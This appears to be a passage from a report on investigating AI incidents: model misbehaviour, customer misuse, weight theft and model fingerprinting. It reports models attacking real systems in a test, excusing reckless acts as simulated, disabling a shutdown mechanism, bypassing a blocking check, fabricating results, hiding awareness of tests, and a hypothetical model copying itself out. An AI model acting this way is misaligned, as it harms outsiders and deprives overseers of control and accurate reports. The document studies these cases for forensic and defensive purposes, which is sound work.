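The newest models improved on Mythos 5, but not on every earlier model. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 per cent, lower than both of the newest models, though they may have been less capable of carrying out the harmful steps.

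Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 scenarios and got very different results. Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. The results differ partly because Anthropic also counted fake identities, while the institute counted only the final step. Both tests found that Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than its successors, and that ranking deserves more trust than any single rate. Anthropic's separate replay of the UK incident gave the same ranking. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs and three other models in 0 to 13 per cent.

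A model can get a low score for reasons other than concern about harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered a payload in the institute's test, but the main reason it gave in its chain of thought was practical difficulty, not harm. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the institute could not tell whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. Any report of such a replication should give the rate of suspicion next to the rate of harm.

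These tests mainly compare models with one another, so none of them isolates a cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds each incident twice, once as reported and once with the reported cause removed. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the reported cause was that development work used the same database as the live site. Current models working in a copy of that set-up wiped the data in about half of their sessions, but in none of 15 sessions when development had a separate temporary database. Across 108 rebuilt cases, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the reported cause present, and in at most 1 per cent with it removed.

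Wang and colleagues also used an ordinary program to check whether harm had occurred, while Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders. Wang and colleagues' method can show that a cause is able to produce the harm, but not that it did so in the actual incident. Still, developers could copy it with little effort. For the Mythos 5 incident, the equivalent test would be to repeat the exercise with a solution available within the permitted scope.

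### Searching the training record

Anthropic then used AI classifiers to search its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning. In the recent models it checked, roughly 2 to 4 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes contained a mild form of it, most often an argument that a shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. In about one in 4,000 Mythos 5 episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In one of these episodes, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved because of design faults.

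The rates did not rise during training, which Anthropic took as a sign that its training was not directly rewarding the behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because training could leave the behaviour equally common in short tasks while making it stronger in long, impossible ones like those in the incidents. The mix of tasks also changed from model to model, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

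The most useful discovery concerned a choice staff had made between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, which it now thinks was a mistake.

To check, researchers went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued from there with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the original checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new version 2.8. This is the closest the assessment comes to a controlled experiment on training. It found something that reduces the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the behaviour started. The researchers could do this only because Anthropic had kept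 the old checkpoint.

### Worrying behaviour with an innocent explanation

Investigators who have spent weeks on a case like Mythos 5's may start to see bad motives where there are none. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which closer study of alarming behaviour found a more benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They had received conflicting instructions, and the behaviour disappeared once researchers told them that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers gave it defamatory material about Anthropic. It had apparently taken the material for the kind of attack it had learned in training to ignore.

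One less innocent explanation on the list is that Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risk. Anthropic's September assessment treats reckless actions by the same model as an earlier sign of misalignment. The disagreement is partly over what counts as misalignment. The forensics researchers call a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. Mythos 5 fits neither definition well, because it seems to have avoided reaching a conclusion that would have meant it should stop. Whether correct information changes the behaviour matters more for choosing a remedy. It did for the models in the shutdown test, but mostly did not for Mythos 5.

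A good way to test a motive is to write down what each explanation predicts, as the same researchers did with Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The model had to submit a small change to a program full of old errors, and in 13 per cent of runs it bypassed the check blocking it instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have advised leaving them when asked as a bystander, and it never did. It also did not try to steer reviewers away from its shortcut when given the chance. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and warned that their failure to find deception could have other explanations.

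### System, context and cognition

These methods tend to draw investigators' attention to the model's mind. Investigators can counter this by considering the three kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish, which lie in the system, its circumstances and the agent's handling of its task. System causes include the standing prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code connecting the model to its tools. Ezell and colleagues call the agent's own errors cognitive, but the term describes how the agent performed and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

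The Opus 4.6 incident has causes of all three kinds:

| Kind of cause | What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Testing the command before the run |
| System: prompt | It wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to search | An accurate prompt that named the permitted systems |
| System: training | Unclear; the model was an early checkpoint with a different mix of training tasks | Unknown |
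| Context: task | The exercise became impossible once the target was unreachable | Ending the run automatically |
| Context: tools | An open route led to the internet | A sealed network |
| Cognition: action | The model gave its target an address that clashed with another machine's | Rejecting duplicate addresses |
| Cognition: understanding | 87 per cent of its reasoning passages treated its targets as part of the exercise, and 1 per cent raised a doubt | Training on cases with unclear ownership |
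| Cognition: decision | It never questioned whether it had permission | A rule to stop and ask |

Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as the most immediate cause of harm, but think they result from the other two kinds of cause. An inquiry that ends with "the model misunderstood" is therefore incomplete. In this case, the broken command was probably the most important cause. The model tried to give up eight times before its session ended. In a separate experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, and the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

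Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, so some rows may change. A table like this also can't show how much each cause contributed. To measure that, investigators have to remove the causes one at a time, as Wang and colleagues do.

### When the cause stays unknown

Anthropic had the transcripts, the models, the training data and its own staff, and still found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. This may be partly because there isn't one. The attack needed an open network, a misleading prompt and a model that would keep going, and removing any of them might have prevented it.

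Even for the model's share of the blame, a conclusive test would mean retraining it repeatedly, removing a different suspected cause each time. Nobody is likely to pay for that at the scale of a leading model. Outsiders are worse placed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions helped to finish the task, but they lacked the training records to check. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds that a model can make a different decision on each run, so no rerun fully reconstructs the original event. A model may also have no single motive.

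A company in this position should publish the explanations it has ruled out, the ones that remain and a rough probability for each. It should then prefer safeguards that work under all of those that remain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out nine days before the assessment of causes. The changes it describes include monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and stricter requirements for outside partners. These changes make sense whether Mythos 5 was confused or reckless.

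A company can also test a fix without knowing why it works. After each tool's output, Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the danger and its consequence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harm fell to 2 per cent. With an equally long note that did not mention the danger, the rate stayed at 83 to 98 per cent across the five models.

When a wrong guess about the cause would do serious harm, the company should act on the worst explanation that is still plausible. For Mythos 5, that would mean not running it in hacking tests that have any route to the internet.

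The developer should not train the next model on the scenarios it uses to check for the behaviour, because a good score after such training would show only that the model had learned them. It should hold some scenarios in reserve, preferably with an outside group such as METR. It should also keep the case open and list events that would restart the investigation, such as a similar incident in another model or a better tool for reading activations. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that researchers who doubt the company's explanation can look for a better one.

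## Investigating misuse by a customer

When investigators suspect a customer of misuse, they have only one set of conversations to work from, whereas researchers can rerun a model hundreds of times to learn why it misbehaved. The customer probably thought nobody would read those conversations, and investigators can't ask what the customer meant without revealing the investigation.

### From a flag to a human reader

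Most cases start when software flags a user's activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that scan its users' activity, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. When one of them flags a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for a deeper inquiry. OpenAI reserves these inquiries for a small number of cases and uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

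Whether a message is misuse often depends on the messages around it. A detailed plan for a shooting may be part of a novel, which the reviewer will discover only by reading the earlier chapters. Several questions that seem harmless individually can look worrying when read in order.

The investigator should find the reported conversation in the developer's own records before acting on an outside tip, because a screenshot is easy to fake and someone with a grudge could send one to get a person banned. If the tip comes from a company that has had a break-in, the investigator can compare the times and network addresses in the company's logs with those in the developer's.

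### Who may open a private conversation

A developer's authority to read conversations comes mainly from the terms and privacy policy its customers accept. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work inside secure systems and must keep what they see confidential. It does not say in that description whether it logs every conversation a reviewer opens, or who checks the log.

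A stalker or a foreign government could exploit an employee who can read anybody's messages. US prosecutors accused a Twitter engineer of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 on behalf of Saudi officials. Requiring every lookup to be tied to an open case would have made his searches easy to spot, because no engineer would have had that many cases.

The log should record who opened a conversation, when, for which case and why, and reviewers should not be able to edit it. A reviewer should start with the flagged conversation and the ones around it. They should need a second person's approval to read a year of someone's history, and their access should end when the case closes. Compliance staff should check a sample of entries every month, including some from cases that found no misuse, because reviewers who read conversations out of curiosity can hide it most easily in those cases.

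Police sometimes approach the developer first. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Developers should be wary of informal tips from officers, which could become a way for police to avoid getting a warrant. Reviewers should examine an account because of such a tip only if they would have done so for the same tip from anyone else.

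### Linking accounts and naming the user

After confirming a breach, investigators look for the user's other accounts by comparing sign-up details, payment cards, network addresses, devices and usage patterns. These comparisons also help catch someone trying to copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Each clue can be misleading, since students at one university may share a network address and a thief may have paid with somebody else's card.

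Searching every account can produce many false matches. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in April, according to Mother Jones (2026). If a combination of clues matches an unrelated account only once in ten million comparisons, a search of every account would still find about 80 strangers alongside the one real match. If investigators search only accounts opened in the same country since the ban, and there are 8 million of these, they should expect less than one false match, and a person can check each result by hand.

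Linking accounts shows that one person or group controls them, but not who it is. Investigators need separate evidence for each further claim: that a named person uses the accounts, that the person works for an organisation, and that the organisation ordered the activity.

In February 2026, OpenAI banned an account that it linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement (Sophia, 2026). The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI interpreted the evidence as a sign of a large, sustained effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent. That is plausible, because few people would write such reports for any other reason. But this interpretation depends on the reports being accurate, and officials often exaggerate their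 results to their superiors.

### Anthropic's ten-day inquiry

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that was using Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its Threat Intelligence team spent the next ten days mapping the campaign. The team banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the team confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

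Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Single conversations revealed less than the wider pattern, because the users posed as security testers. Requests arrived several times a second, too fast for a person to send, and the model read far more data than it wrote. Anthropic concluded that the model was analysing stolen material.

In the transcripts, Claude often overstated its success and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. An investigator who counted break-ins from the transcripts alone would have counted too many. The victims' logs are better evidence of the harm, and asking for them also warns the victims.

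If investigators ban accounts one at a time, the group learns from the first ban that it is being watched. Waiting to ban them all together gives investigators a fuller picture but lets the harm continue. Anthropic's choice not to wait seems right for break-ins in progress. Waiting would also have been hard to justify for a dating scam that OpenAI shut down, which OpenAI thought was probably defrauding hundreds of men a month. A few days' delay is easier to defend for an influence operation that hardly anyone has seen.

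Security researchers complained about what Anthropic left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed to the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic also did not explain why it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. It may have shared the indicators and its reasons with the authorities and the industry partners it notified, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

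Anthropic claimed that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't explain how it calculated the percentage. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1 and 14 per cent of the work in these examples. They also chose the targets and approved the major steps, so their share of the responsibility was much larger.

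Anthropic corrected its shorter summary a day after publishing it. The summary originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, but the correct description was thousands of requests, often several per second.

These weaknesses don't affect the bans, but accusing a government requires more proof. A developer should at least name the kinds of evidence it relied on, such as working hours, language or overlap with a known group, even if the details must stay secret. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report has labels for 37 groups, so readers increasingly need to know what such labels are based on.

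### Warning, banning and telling others

A warning suits a user who seems not to know the rules, but it also alerts a user who is knowingly breaking them that the developer has noticed. OpenAI is automating part of this step. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A pause could give a reviewer time to review the account, but only if it also opens a case.

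A ban is the normal response to a confirmed breach. OpenAI lets people appeal, which is necessary because it will mistakenly ban some novelists and researchers. A notice to a victim should give the times and systems involved and come through a contact the victim can verify, since an unexpected email about a break-in looks like a scam.

Banned customers can go to a competitor. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, including likely attackers and the traces they leave. Recipients may use the information only for defined safety purposes. This should help with a group like GTG-1002. It probably wouldn't help with someone who threatens a school, because the agreement covers only risks that are distinctive to the most advanced AI.

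### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a member of staff at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

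The activity had to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" to meet the threshold for a referral, OpenAI said in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI has refused to show the conversations to the provincial government, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, so outsiders can't judge how close the case came to the threshold. The attack was eight months away, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense. The people who decided may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was the problem.

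Lawsuits that the victims' lawyers filed in September also blame people at OpenAI. They allege that the company's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon.

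Reporting to Kwon is better than reporting to public relations, but it still leaves the decision with an executive who has a business to protect. An executive who rejects a recommendation to call the police should have to write down the reason, and somebody outside that chain of command should review it within days.

The ban may have made things worse, because it ended OpenAI's view of that account without alerting anyone who could have helped. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI already held the name, email and network addresses for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If so, searching for her name every few weeks after the ban would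 probably have found the second account.

OpenAI has since loosened its test. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at the company, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI sees a risk. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. The minister, Evan Solomon, responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

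OpenAI's policy still used the phrase "imminent and credible risk" in April, so the change is mostly in what counts as evidence of such a risk. The commitment is also firmer, since OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it "may" refer such cases and in April that it notifies the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about two a day, or one for roughly every four million users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure and no breakdown by outcome, so we can't tell from this number whether the new threshold is right. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be most useful if it said in how many referrals police found a real danger, and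 how many of the people OpenAI decided not to refer later hurt somebody.

Companies make many more referrals where the law gives them less discretion. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

### How low the threshold should be

The main argument for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police is privacy. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) points out that almost everything people write passes through some company's software, so a duty to report suspicious words would be hard to confine to chatbots. Users could face police investigations over private writing, and companies would watch them more closely. Geist would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would make it publish its standards and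 yearly totals. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they get. OpenAI's reason for caution was that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

The best reply is that a developer knows too little to make the decision alone. Police in Tumbler Ridge had gone to the user's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them. Someone with both this history and the conversations OpenAI held could have judged the danger better than either OpenAI or the police. British Columbia adds that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI's staff had also read the messages by then, so the user had already lost much of her privacy.

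Nobody knows whether a call would have prevented the attack. British Columbia says it could have, but the police already knew about the user. Therapists in California have faced a similar problem since 1976, when the state's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist in that case had told the campus police, who detained the patient briefly and let him go. The patient later killed the woman he had threatened.

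A developer could assess how serious a threat is separately from how soon it might be carried out. If an attack may be hours away, the reviewer should call the emergency services. If the threat is credible but has no date, the developer should send it to a threat assessment team, where mental health and police specialists gather information from several sources before deciding what to do. The team should get only the relevant passages, not the person's whole history. A low threshold is much easier to defend for referring a case to such a team than for sending officers to someone's door.

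Canada's Bill C-34 is closer to Geist's proposal. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that chatbot companies would have to publish statistics and their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a suspected risk of death or serious injury. They would not have to notify anyone, but if a user expressed an intention to do something that could cause death, they would have to interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

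The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push companies to report more to the police. That could happen, though the bill as Osler describes it imposes no penalty for keeping a high reporting threshold. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

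### Businesses, governments and customers without records

Developers sell business plans partly on the promise that they won't look at what employees write. In April more than nine million people used ChatGPT through such plans. An industry source told Mother Jones that these plans are often a "total blind spot", though OpenAI reserves the right to monitor them for safety. A threat assessment specialist who had seen about half a dozen cases involving chatbots said most were about workplace violence.

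Suppose a monitor flags messages in which an employee of a logistics company writes about shooting a supervisor. The company probably knows who the employee is, but the developer may not. However, the account's administrator could be the supervisor or the employee. The contract should therefore name a security contact and a substitute. It should also require the company to preserve its records on request. If an attack seems imminent, the developer should call the police before contacting the company.

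Some businesses build their own products on a developer's model, and the developer may know the users of those products only by code numbers. The developer then has to ask the business to identify the user and act, and can cut off the business's access if the business refuses.

Government customers are harder to investigate. They may run a model on their own systems, where the developer can't monitor it, and the police themselves may be misusing it. In an article about Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance with Claude, SiliconANGLE (2025) asked how far a company can control a product after selling it to a government.

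It helps to find out whether an official is breaking the agency's rules or the agency is breaking the developer's rules. In the United States, a developer can report the official to the agency's inspector general, who can demand records. If the agency has adopted the forbidden use as policy, there may be little left to investigate, and the developer has to decide whether to keep supplying the agency.

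When a developer has agreed not to keep a customer's text, investigators have only what the billing system and the monitors recorded. If the espionage case had involved such a customer, Anthropic could still have seen the speed of the requests and the imbalance between input and output, because developers count both for billing. It could have closed the accounts, but it could not have warned the targets because it would not have known their names.

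Such agreements should therefore contain an exception. When a monitor raises a serious flag, the developer should be able to keep that account's text from then on, for a fixed period, and ask the customer for its own logs of what came before. Customers should know about the exception when they sign. It affects only flagged accounts and gives an innocent customer a way to clear itself, though an honest hospital or law firm may dislike it.

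## Investigating suspected theft of model weights

A developer can ban an abusive customer or retrain a misbehaving model, but it can't take back stolen weights. The theft leaves the original in place and doesn't stop any system from working, so it can go unnoticed. Even after one copy is stolen, investigators can prevent a second theft and find out whether the stolen copy is complete and usable.

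There seems to be no published investigation into the theft of an unreleased model from a leading developer. The known leaks involved models that developers had already shared. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA models online about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a company that was a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a model that the company had early access to. US prosecutions over data-centre designs and secretly recorded meetings are the best guide to how an inquiry into an insider can go right or wrong.

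The thief may also be a foreign state, a supplier or the model itself. The EU's code of practice for AI developers counts a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat, as Kodama and Chen note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026).

| Possible thief | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Access logs, badge records, the company laptop | The suspect may notice and destroy evidence |
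| Foreign state | Network traces, compared with those of other victims | The company can't see other victims' records |
| Cloud supplier or testing partner | The supplier's own logs | The supplier controls them and may be at fault |
| The model | Transcripts, checked against network logs | Agents may have altered the records |

These four can overlap, since a state can recruit an employee. The developer should keep all four in mind until the evidence rules some out. The first day's work is much the same for each.

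### Finding out what left

The investigator first needs a list of every copy of the model, including old checkpoints, the compressed versions that serve customers, and copies held by cloud suppliers and testing partners. In July, while shutting down a model, OpenAI overlooked one of its checkpoints for six days. If the investigator's list had a similar gap, they could clear every copy on it and miss the stolen one.

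The investigator next identifies which accounts opened the files, a narrower group than those with permission to. If 120 people have permission to read a checkpoint but only nine accounts opened it in the relevant month, the investigator can concentrate on those nine. The investigator then has to show that each account's owner was the person using it, by comparing logins with devices, locations and working hours.

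If the weights were encrypted, records of access to the decryption keys matter as much as records of access to the files, because the files are of little use without the key. Investigators should also look for stolen credentials that nobody has cancelled and for new openings to the internet. OpenAI said that on 19 July its agents created public entry points that may have exposed part of its research system to outside traffic. A developer that finds such an opening should check for unauthorised access to its weight stores, even if nobody has reported a theft.

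Finally, investigators should look for single large uploads and also add up what each account and machine sent to each destination over several months. The totals can be ambiguous. If the checkpoint takes up two terabytes and half a terabyte was sent out, the thief may have a quarter of the model, which would probably not work, or a complete copy that the company had compressed to a quarter of the size. Until investigators can rule out a complete copy, the company should plan as if the thief has one.

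### Locking the weights down

OpenAI's response in July is the best public example of containment, though it was not a response to theft. On 25 July, having already restricted access to the weights, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began encrypting the checkpoints under new keys so that the old keys would no longer work.

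These steps have limits in a theft. Rekeying protects the developer's own files from someone who has stolen a key, but does nothing about a readable copy that has already been taken. Removing files from their original locations can destroy the record of who last opened them, so somebody has to save that record first. Everyone who used the model will also notice that it has gone, which could alert the thief. That hardly mattered in July because there was no thief.

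If the suspect is an employee, changing the keys for the whole research group at once is less likely to alert them. A company that changes its keys every month can do this without lying to its staff. It can leave the suspect's email and calendar working for a few days while it copies records. It should not leave their access to the weights in place to watch what they do, because they need only one successful copy to steal the weights.

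### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding worked at Google on software for the data centres that train its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes in unusual detail how Google discovered what he had done. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The trade secrets in them concerned chips and data-centre software, not model weights.

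Google did not notice Ding uploading files until 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more while in China. On 8 December, a Google investigator asked him about this upload. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google, and he signed an affidavit saying he had permanently deleted them. Google did not yet know about his earlier uploads or his ties to two Chinese start-ups.

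Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference as the chief executive of one of the start-ups. It then suspended his network access, locked his laptop, searched his history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

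The interview on 8 December seems to have come too early. It warned Ding before Google had searched records it already held, and he kept his network access for another three weeks. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, which would be after he signed the affidavit.

On 8 December, Google knew of only one set of uploads, and cutting off everyone who saves work to a personal account would be harsh, since most of them are not thieves. But searching an employee's upload history takes little effort and does little harm if they are innocent, so investigators should do it before the interview.

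The affidavit was a worse idea, because a suspect who deletes stolen files on request destroys the evidence. The company should first get copies of the employee's devices and accounts, with the employee's consent or a court order, and then have its own analysts confirm the deletion.

Google found the first uploads about 19 months after they happened. If it had kept its logs for only 18 months, it would have lost its records of the first five weeks of uploads. Logs of access to weights are small and worth keeping for at least three years.

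In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* explains that the question was what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Most of the indictment's evidence about Chinese government policy dated from November and December 2023.

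On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, as Hess reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Google's logs were strong evidence of what Ding took, but they could not show whom he meant to help. A developer's report on a theft should address these two questions separately.

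### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that Abdulrahman Alfozan, one of its engineers, had planted it, and told the FBI. It also installed a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

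OpenAI held off confronting Alfozan. It restricted his access in stages, put him on leave, took back his equipment and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, as Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. He had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days later, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

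This went better than Google's first interview with Ding, but watching a suspect is risky. The complaint alleges that in the days before his arrest, Alfozan left a bag containing a second recorder in another room. A person trying to copy weights could do irreversible damage in the same time. OpenAI has said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

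The case has also changed since the arrest. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or theft of trade secrets. In a filing on 23 November, they said Alfozan had probably captured trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). The next day a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. The judge still released him on bail and said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting conversations, and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His trial is due to begin on 20 January.

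When an employee leaves for a competitor, a civil court can sometimes act faster than prosecutors. In 2025 xAI accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying confidential files before he left for OpenAI. A judge barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that the files were gone, according to CCN's *Elon Musk*. Requiring that confirmation is safer than trusting a suspect's affidavit. Proof that an employee took files does not show that the new employer wanted them. xAI also sued OpenAI, but the same judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports.

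### Proving that a model is a copy

If someone at an AI developer thinks a model on a file-sharing site or behind a competitor's chatbot is the developer's own, the best test depends on whether investigators can get the model's weights.

If investigators can examine the suspect weights, they can easily recognise an exact copy because its hash will match the original's. An altered copy takes more work to identify. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models are almost uncorrelated. In a block of a million weights, the correlation between two unrelated models would rarely be further from zero than 0.003. A copy that somebody has trained a little further will usually have a much higher correlation with the original, though heavy retraining lowers it.

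A high similarity score shows that two models have a common ancestor, but not that anyone stole weights, since many companies legitimately build on the same openly published models. Comparing summary figures is less reliable than comparing the weights themselves. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied the claim. The comparison used a short list of numbers, and models of similar design might share such a pattern by chance.

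If investigators can only ask the suspected model questions, they have to look for distinctive answers. In June 2024 three young researchers withdrew a model called Llama 3-V after users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM, a model from Tsinghua University and the start-up ModelBest. Llama 3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo strips that the Tsinghua team had scanned and labelled privately, and it made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's. This evidence was persuasive because Llama 3-V was unlikely to have gained the skill from another source.

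Developers can also plant such evidence in advance by training the model to give odd answers to secret prompts, called fingerprints. Suppose a developer plants 20 fingerprints, and an unrelated model would give each odd answer by chance once in 1,000 tries. If the suspected model gives at least five of the 20 odd answers, the probability of a coincidence is about one in 65 billion, assuming the chances are independent. Developers can therefore recognise a copy even if it has lost most of its fingerprints.

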